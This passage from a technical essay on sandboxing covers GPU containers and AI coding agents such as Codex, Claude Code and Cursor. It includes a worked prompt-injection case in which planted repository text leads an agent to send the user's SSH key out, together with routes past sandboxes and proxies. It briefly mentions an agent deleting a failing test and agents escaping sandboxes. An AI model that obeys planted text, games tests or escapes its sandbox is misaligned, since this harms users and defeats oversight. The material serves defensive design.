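Neither explanation fully accounts for the OpenShell case. Turning Landlock off should have fixed the problem if the read-only /proc had been the only obstacle, and the developers' fix would not have helped if CUDA could never start without memfd_create. The user's program used NVIDIA's Omniverse graphics software and may have needed something that a basic CUDA test does not. NVIDIA's documentation lists memfd_create as blocked in every sandbox, with no setting to change it, and includes none of the remedies the user proposed.

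The user preferred the proposal to allow memfd_create only with the flag MFD_NOEXEC_SEAL. *Introduction of non-executable mfd*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that the resulting file is not executable and that nobody can make it executable later. A filter can require the flag but cannot add it to a call, so the proposal works only if the CUDA library already sets the flag. Otherwise, the operator could allow the call and use the kernel setting vm.memfd_noexec to make such files non-executable by default.

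The fix that OpenShell adopted, making /proc writable, may let one process in the sandbox change another's memory by writing to the other's memory file in /proc, if the kernel's tracing rules allow it. OpenShell's filter blocks process_vm_writev to prevent such changes. OpenShell's developers later worked on a narrower rule that had to cover programs that start later, such as a CUDA test launched by a shell script, as well as the sandbox's first process.

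The failure would have been easier to diagnose if the filter had killed the process. In a similar case, the virtual-machine program QEMU crashed under its own filter with the message "Bad system call", which points to seccomp. QEMU had apparently created a new process while preparing its graphics, after the filter had taken effect. OpenShell's filter instead returned an error, and a CUDA user saw only a general operating-system error. OpenShell's tests had relied on nvidia-smi, and the roadmap adds a basic CUDA program to them. Operators can test a GPU sandbox better with the three lines at the start of this section than with nvidia-smi.

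### Flaws in the tools that prepare GPU containers

Before a GPU container starts, a tool on the host has to place the device files and Nvidia's libraries inside it. The tool runs with high privileges and reads settings that may come from the container's image. If it handles them unsafely, whoever made the image can get the tool to run code on the host. The container's system-call filter can't prevent this because it does not apply to the tool. *NVIDIAScape*, a blog post by Loft, which sells container isolation, discusses one such breakout.

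gVisor does not remove this risk, since it can use the same Nvidia tool to prepare its containers. Operators need to keep the tool up to date and be careful about whose images they run. A user namespace could limit the damage from other escapes, because a process that is administrator inside the container would be an unprivileged user on the host. With GPUs, however, even this is uncertain. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* states that nobody has verified its Kubernetes GPU plugin with user namespaces, and OpenShell logs a warning when a sandbox uses both.

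### Giving a virtual machine the whole GPU

With GPU passthrough, the host assigns a physical GPU to one virtual machine, and Nvidia's driver runs in the guest kernel. The matrix multiplication goes through the same stages as before, but the guest kernel handles every ioctl call. The host uses the IOMMU, hardware that limits which main memory a device can access, to restrict the GPU to the virtual machine's own memory.

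| | Filtered process | gVisor with nvproxy | Virtual machine with its own GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Nvidia's driver runs | Host kernel | Host kernel | Guest kernel |
| Commands that the workload can send to it | All those under the numbers that the filter allows | Those on gVisor's lists for that driver version | All, unless the guest has a sandbox of its own |
| What a flaw in the driver can give an attacker | The host | The host | The guest |
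| Who chooses the driver version | The host's operator | The host's operator, from gVisor's selection | Whoever runs the guest |

An attacker needs another flaw in the virtual-machine software, the IOMMU configuration or the GPU itself to get from the guest to the host. Because the GPU is reused after the virtual machine shuts down, the operator has to reset it and clear its memory before the next customer gets it, and has to trust that the previous customer could not tamper with its firmware.

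The main drawback is that customers can no longer share a GPU unless the hardware can split it. The cloud platform in Unikraft's *Release 12* (2026) keeps a GPU assigned to an instance until the customer deletes the instance, even while it is not running. If a coding agent needs a GPU for two minutes an hour, this leaves an expensive device idle nearly all the time. The host also cannot lend the guest's unused memory to other guests, because the GPU could access any of the guest's main memory at any time, so the host must keep it all in place. Loft also lists slower performance and trouble with recent drivers as drawbacks, but it sells an alternative to virtual machines and gives no measurements to support the claim.

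The two designs combine well. Google's cloud passes GPUs through to its virtual machines, and its Kubernetes service can run gVisor inside them. nvproxy still exposes the host driver, but the host is then one customer's virtual machine. An attacker who exploits the driver can take over that virtual machine and the other containers on it, but still has to break out of it to reach another customer.

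## Sandboxes for code written by language models

A coding agent on a developer's laptop normally starts its commands with the developer's own permissions. In a JavaScript project it might ask to run `npm test`, and a developer who types the same thing many times a day will probably approve it. What the command does depends on a line in the project's package.json file:

`"test": "node tools/prepare.js && jest"`

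Npm passes this line to a shell, which runs prepare.js and then the test program jest. Anyone who can change either file, including the agent at an earlier step, can change what `npm test` does without changing the text on the approval prompt.

### Judging the text or limiting the process

Arrange Act Assert, a developer's blog, describes the same problem with `npm install`. The reviewer judges only the step on the screen, and the agent then acts on whatever that step set up.

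Software that compares commands with a list of approved texts can't always determine which code a command will run. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, can run most commands without asking when the sandbox is on. To limit the problem, it still asks before running `FOO=bar npm test`, because a variable in front of a command can change which program runs. A rule that checks only the command's text can't catch an altered prepare.js, because the command is still `npm test`.

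Asking a person to approve every command works only for a while, because people stop reading the prompts as they accumulate, especially when running several agents at once. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, calls this approval fatigue.

Operating-system limits also cover npm, node and anything that prepare.js starts, because child processes inherit them. Anthropic notes that this boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

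Where the check runs also matters. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, an agent that manages files, email and other accounts for its user, and three similar systems. All four checked file access at the same privilege level they used to process untrusted input, so an attacker who took over the part that reads the input could also defeat the check. The study left out coding agents, which it describes as more tightly controlled, but they also have tools that run outside their sandboxes.

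### What the sandboxes allow by default

The local sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use much the same mechanisms, according to Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. WSL2 in the table is a Linux environment inside Windows.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | Yes | No |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | bubblewrap and a seccomp filter | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter |
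| Windows | Its own sandbox, or the Linux one in WSL2 | The Linux one in WSL2; otherwise none |
| Where commands can write | The workspace and temporary directories | The working directory and a temporary directory |
| What they can read | Nearly the whole disk | Nearly the whole disk |
| What they can reach on the network | Nothing | Nothing until the user or a setting allows a host |

Cursor introduced its sandbox on macOS, also using Seatbelt. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, the developers chose this approach over a very detailed list of permitted commands. The agent can run commands without asking, but those commands have no network access. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026) names Landlock and seccomp as the mechanisms used on Linux.

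Parts of the writable project need extra protection. A Git hook is a script in the .git directory that Git runs at certain moments, such as before a commit. If a sandboxed command could add a hook, the developer's next commit would run it outside the sandbox. Codex therefore makes the whole .git directory read-only, so an ordinary commit needs approval. Claude Code permits commits but protects the hooks and Git's configuration. The code editor Zed does not let its agent ask for permission to write there.

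Claude Code also protects its own settings, because a command that could edit them could grant itself more access. But the agent must be able to edit package.json and prepare.js to do its job. If the developer later runs `npm test` in an ordinary terminal, those files run without a sandbox.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and local servers that add tools run with the user's full access. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has set it to exit.

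### What the Codex filter does

The source code in docs.rs' *zerobox-linux-sandbox 0.3.3*, a published fork of Codex's Linux sandbox, shows the system-call filter in full. It is a deny list, which returns EPERM for the calls below and allows all others:

| When | What the filter refuses |
|---|---|
| Network off or restricted to a proxy | ptrace, the two calls that read or write another process's memory, and the three io_uring calls |
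| Network off | Also connect, accept, accept4, bind, listen, sendto and seven related calls, and any new socket that is not a UNIX socket |
| Network restricted to a proxy | Also any new socket that is not for IPv4 or IPv6, and pairs of connected UNIX sockets |
| Network fully open | Nothing, because the sandbox installs no filter |

With the network off, the filter blocks 19 calls outright and restricts two more by their first argument. It blocks the AF_ALG sockets used in Copy Fail, but commands can still reach most of the kernel's other code. The filter is meant mainly to enforce the network rule and stop commands from tampering with other processes. Leaving most calls open is understandable for an agent that may run any compiler or test suite, but it gives much less protection against kernel flaws than the allow list for an inference server.

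Proxy mode reverses the socket rules because the command reaches the proxy through a bridge. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* describes how Bubblewrap gives the command a network namespace with no outside connection. A small bridge inside the namespace accepts internet connections and forwards them over a UNIX socket to the proxy on the host. The command needs internet sockets to reach the bridge, and the ban on new UNIX sockets stops it from bypassing the bridge.

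The last row of the table means that, in this code, a user who turns on unrestricted network access also loses the rules on ptrace and io_uring, even though those rules have little to do with downloading a package.

The filter used to have a larger role. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that in November 2025, Codex used Landlock for files and seccomp to block the network. OpenAI didn't add the io_uring calls to the deny list until February 2026, so before then a command could presumably have used io_uring to get around the socket rules. Today the network namespace would stop the connection even if the filter missed it.

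The filter has also been too strict. Thompson's *Fix AF_UNIX, sockpair, recvfrom in linux sandbox* reports that the Rust tool `cargo clippy` failed because it uses a pair of UNIX sockets to communicate with its child processes. The fix permits these sockets and the `recvfrom` call.

Bolin later permitted sendmsg and recvmsg as well in *fix*, arguing that the sandbox should keep dangerous file descriptors away from the process instead of treating the system call as the boundary. This works for internet sockets, which the process cannot create when the network is off. It works less well for UNIX sockets because the filter cannot read a message's destination, so a process could still send messages to some local services, such as the system log.

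Claude Code's optional filter blocks only UNIX sockets, but this closes an important gap because it keeps commands from reaching Docker's control socket.

### Exceptions and who approves them

Nearly every project eventually needs something outside the default limits. The products offer several kinds of exception:

| Exception | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| One more directory | An additional writable root | An allowWrite entry |
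| One more website | A domain rule for the proxy | Approval at a prompt, or an allowedDomains entry |
| One command outside the sandbox | Approval at a prompt, or a rule for commands that start a certain way | Approval of an unsandboxed retry, or an excludedCommands entry |
| No limits at all | Full-access mode | Turning the sandbox off |

Cursor added domain lists in version 2.5. Users can allow only the domains listed in a project file, allow those plus Cursor's defaults, or allow all network access (Cursor).

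A command excluded from the sandbox runs without any of its restrictions, whereas allowing access to an extra directory or website leaves the other restrictions in place. Anthropic gives the example of `docker compose`, which does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. If the user excludes it, the agent can write a Docker Compose configuration file and then run that file with the user's full access.

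An old approval can also let a command run outside the sandbox when the user does not expect it. Suppose a developer once told Claude Code that it may always run `curl`, which transfers data over the network. If the sandbox then blocks a curl command, that approval lets Claude Code retry it outside the sandbox without a prompt. The strict sandbox mode setting turns off these retries.

A second model can replace the person who approves requests to act outside the sandbox. Codex has an optional reviewer agent that checks these requests for signs of data theft, credential searches and destructive actions. It does not review actions the sandbox already permits. OpenAI's employees must run Codex in a sandbox that allows expected websites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI).

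These sandboxes reduce interruptions. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that most of the remaining requests are for internet access. Anthropic saw 84% fewer permission prompts in internal tests, according to TrueFoundry. The two companies counted different things, so their percentages do not show which sandbox is better. Prompts also fall partly because the products approve sandboxed commands automatically. Neither number measures how many harmful actions the sandboxes prevented.

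### A repository that asks for a key

Suppose a developer clones an unfamiliar project and asks an agent to fix a failing test. A paragraph written for agents in one of the project's documents claims that the tests work only after the agent has sent ~/.ssh/id_ed25519, the developer's private key, to a registration site at files.example. The agent believes this and writes a script to send the key.

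| Step | What can stop it | What lets it succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the planted text | Only the model's own judgement | The text looks like ordinary setup instructions |
| The script reads the key | A rule that denies access to ~/.ssh | The default settings of Codex and Claude Code |
| The script connects to files.example | The network namespace, the filter or the proxy | Someone approves the site |
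| The agent tries again outside the sandbox | The user, a reviewer model or strict mode | An earlier rule that covers the command |
| The script sends the key to a site that is already allowed | A proxy that inspects the contents | A proxy that checks only the site's name |

With default settings, the script's openat call succeeds because the whole disk is readable. The filter could not have prevented this because the path is in memory, which the filter cannot read. In Codex, the script then tries to open an internet socket, and the call fails with EPERM. In Claude Code, the script's request goes to the proxy, which does not forward it because nobody has allowed files.example. A process controlled by the attacker's instructions has read the key, but the key has not left the machine.

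Claude Code then asks the developer whether to allow the site. In Zed, such a request includes the agent's reason for making it. The reason helps the developer when an uncompromised agent needs a package, but here the attacker has misled the agent, so it may well give a harmless-sounding reason such as "required for test setup".

The attacker could also avoid the prompt if, for example, the developer has already allowed github.com because the project downloads code from it. In the planted text, the attacker can give the agent an access token for the attacker's own GitHub repository and tell it to upload the key there. Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default, so it lets the upload through as a connection to an allowed host. Anthropic warns about this risk for broad domains such as github.com, and says a program may also be able to reach a forbidden site by giving the proxy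 the name of an allowed one.

A better defence is to make the key unreadable. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, still in beta, that can do this for Codex:

```
default_permissions = "project-edit"

[permissions.project-edit]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.project-edit.filesystem]
"~/.ssh" = "deny"
```

The script's openat call would now fail, so the attacker could no longer use an allowed website to steal the key. Claude Code has a similar setting, but it covers only shell commands, so the built-in Read tool needs its own rule. Without that rule, the agent could read the key with the tool and copy it into a command that contacts GitHub.

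### Using a credential without seeing it

Agents need some credentials, for example to open a pull request on GitHub. Claude Code can mask a credential by giving a sandboxed command a placeholder instead. When the command sends a request to an approved host, the proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real credential. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this.

Masking works for tokens that programs include in their requests. It would not work for the SSH key in the example, because a program uses that key to calculate a signature and never sends the key itself. Masking stops a misled agent from copying the token to another machine, but the agent could still ask GitHub to do anything that the token permits.

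In the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, a setup phase has network access and can use secrets to install packages. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, so planted text cannot make the agent reveal them. The agent also works offline by default. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic likewise argues that credentials kept out of the sandbox cannot be leaked from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected way to finish its task.

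### ClawLess: from permissions to system calls

Settings such as "deny ~/.ssh" describe what an agent may do with a file, but system calls are much more detailed. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to translate such settings to the level of system calls. The design assumes that an agent can carry out sophisticated attacks and that somebody will eventually trick it into doing so.

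ClawLess defines permissions for three scopes: the agent itself, a sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads or writes, and the monitor that enforces the rules. Some of the translation looks like this:

| Permission | System calls for a file | System calls for a socket |
|---|---|---|
| Read | read, mmap, sendfile | recvfrom, recvmsg |
| Write | write, mmap, sendfile | sendto, sendmsg |
| NoExecute | Forbids execve | None |
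| Visible | stat | stat |

A process that calls sendfile needs both Read permission for the source and Write permission for the destination, because the call copies data directly from a file to another file or a socket. The Visible permission lets the agent refer to a credential without reading it, but this isn't enough to log in anywhere, so ClawLess would also need something like Claude Code's proxy to insert the real value.

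A basic rule is that a less trusted scope may never have more permissions than a more trusted one:

`P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)`

Here P is the set of permissions that a scope has for an object e. The model uses NoExecute instead of Execute so that the sandbox's set stays smaller than the agent's, even though downloaded scripts should run only in the sandbox. It treats the ban on execution as a permission that the agent holds. The solver Z3 checks the policy for contradictions before it takes effect. If a developer allows the agent to run a downloaded script directly, Z3 reports that this breaks the rule.

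ClawLess also has rules that depend on what has already happened. For the private key, one of them would be:

`Read ∈ P(key, Agent, t) ⇒ □ ¬ Write ∈ P(socket, Agent)`

The square means "from now on". If the agent reads the key at time t, it may not write to an outbound socket after that. Until then it can use the network freely, so the developer does not have to choose between network access and a readable key for the whole session. This rule would stop the upload to GitHub in the example, which a list of allowed sites cannot do.

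But the agent also needs a connection to its language model. If the rule covers that connection, the agent stops working as soon as it reads a sensitive file. If the rule exempts it, the agent may send the key to the model's provider as part of the conversation. The rule also does not track copies of the data, so the agent could write the key into a source file, which the developer could then publish with the next commit.

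ClawLess enforces its policies by combining gVisor with BPF code that the kernel runs at the start of each system call. The handler for read, for example, looks up the descriptor's path and compares it with the policy. Lu and colleagues do not explain how a failed check stops the call. The hook is made for observing calls, and blocking them requires an additional mechanism, as SysComb's design shows. They also report no timings and no tests against attacks, so although the policy language is promising, its enforcement is still unproven.

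### SideKernel and the people who use no sandbox

Prasakis surveyed 80 people, mostly engineers, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) currently ran the agents in an isolation environment, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 (51%) had never done so.

Those 35 could give more than one reason:

| Reason for never using a sandbox | People |
|---|---|
| Never considered it | 21 |
| Did not know of a good option | 11 |
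| Benefit did not seem worth the effort | 9 |
| The agent's built-in sandbox was enough | 7 |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects the share among ordinary developers to be lower than 38%. But the survey may undercount sandbox use. The 7 people who gave the fourth reason counted as non-users although they relied on a built-in sandbox, and others may run Codex's default sandbox without thinking of it as one. The survey is small and its respondents came through personal and university contacts, so it is better evidence that many people never consider using a sandbox than of the exact percentage.

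Among the 33 current and former users, 8 had trouble with ports and networking, 8 disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files. Prasakis designed SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Claude Code on macOS, around these complaints:

| Complaint | SideKernel's solution | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing files | It mounts the current directory automatically. Other files need approval on the Mac | The agent can change or delete anything in that directory |
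| Ports and networking | A server that starts in the sandbox becomes available on the Mac automatically | A hijacked agent can offer a malicious service there |
| Repeated setup | A `save` command keeps installed packages for later sandboxes | A hijacked agent might save something harmful too |
| Repeated logins | A proxy on the Mac adds Claude's login to requests | Other secrets are not yet supported |

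In the repository example, the script would find no private key, because the developer's home directory is not in the virtual machine. SideKernel can also block all network traffic except the connection to Claude's model. It cannot yet allow individual websites while blocking the rest, so a task that needs only one package server may have to be given access to the whole internet.

Prasakis compared five sandboxes on 23 features related to the complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12. Prasakis wrote SideKernel and chose the tests. The scores count which features exist, not how easy they are to use. Nobody measured whether developers who tried SideKernel kept using it. Nine of the 26 current sandbox users reported no significant difficulties, so better features may increase adoption less than turning a sandbox on by default.

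### Permitted actions that nobody wanted

Suppose an agent cannot fix a failing test and deletes it instead. The kernel receives an unlink call for a file in the workspace, where the agent is allowed to delete files. It would receive the same call if the agent were deleting old build output. Critics of filtering can fairly object that a system-call filter cannot distinguish the harmful deletion from the harmless one. The same problem arises when a program connects to an allowed database and erases a table.

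More detailed rules do not solve this problem. ClawLess's rules can depend on the agent's earlier actions but not on the developer's intent. A reviewer model can take the developer's request into account but may misjudge it, and Codex does not send deletions inside the workspace to its reviewer.

A sandbox can contain a bad action without recognising it. If commands can write only to the workspace and have no network access, the worst they can normally do is ruin the workspace, and the developer can restore most of it from a copy elsewhere. This is true whether the agent misunderstood the task or followed an attacker's text. There is a strong reason to keep the limits narrow, because each allowed website, readable credential and command excluded from the sandbox adds to what a mistake can damage. After enough of these exceptions, the sandbox gives very little protection.

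Damage within the sandbox's limits can also spread later. If the agent adds a subtle flaw to the project's code and the developer publishes it, the flaw reaches customers, so somebody still has to review the changes.

The reply also depends on the agent being unable to break out, but AI agents have already escaped from sandboxes. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers who build their own agents to run the generated code in isolated environments, such as virtual machines, and to use separate environments for users who must not share data.
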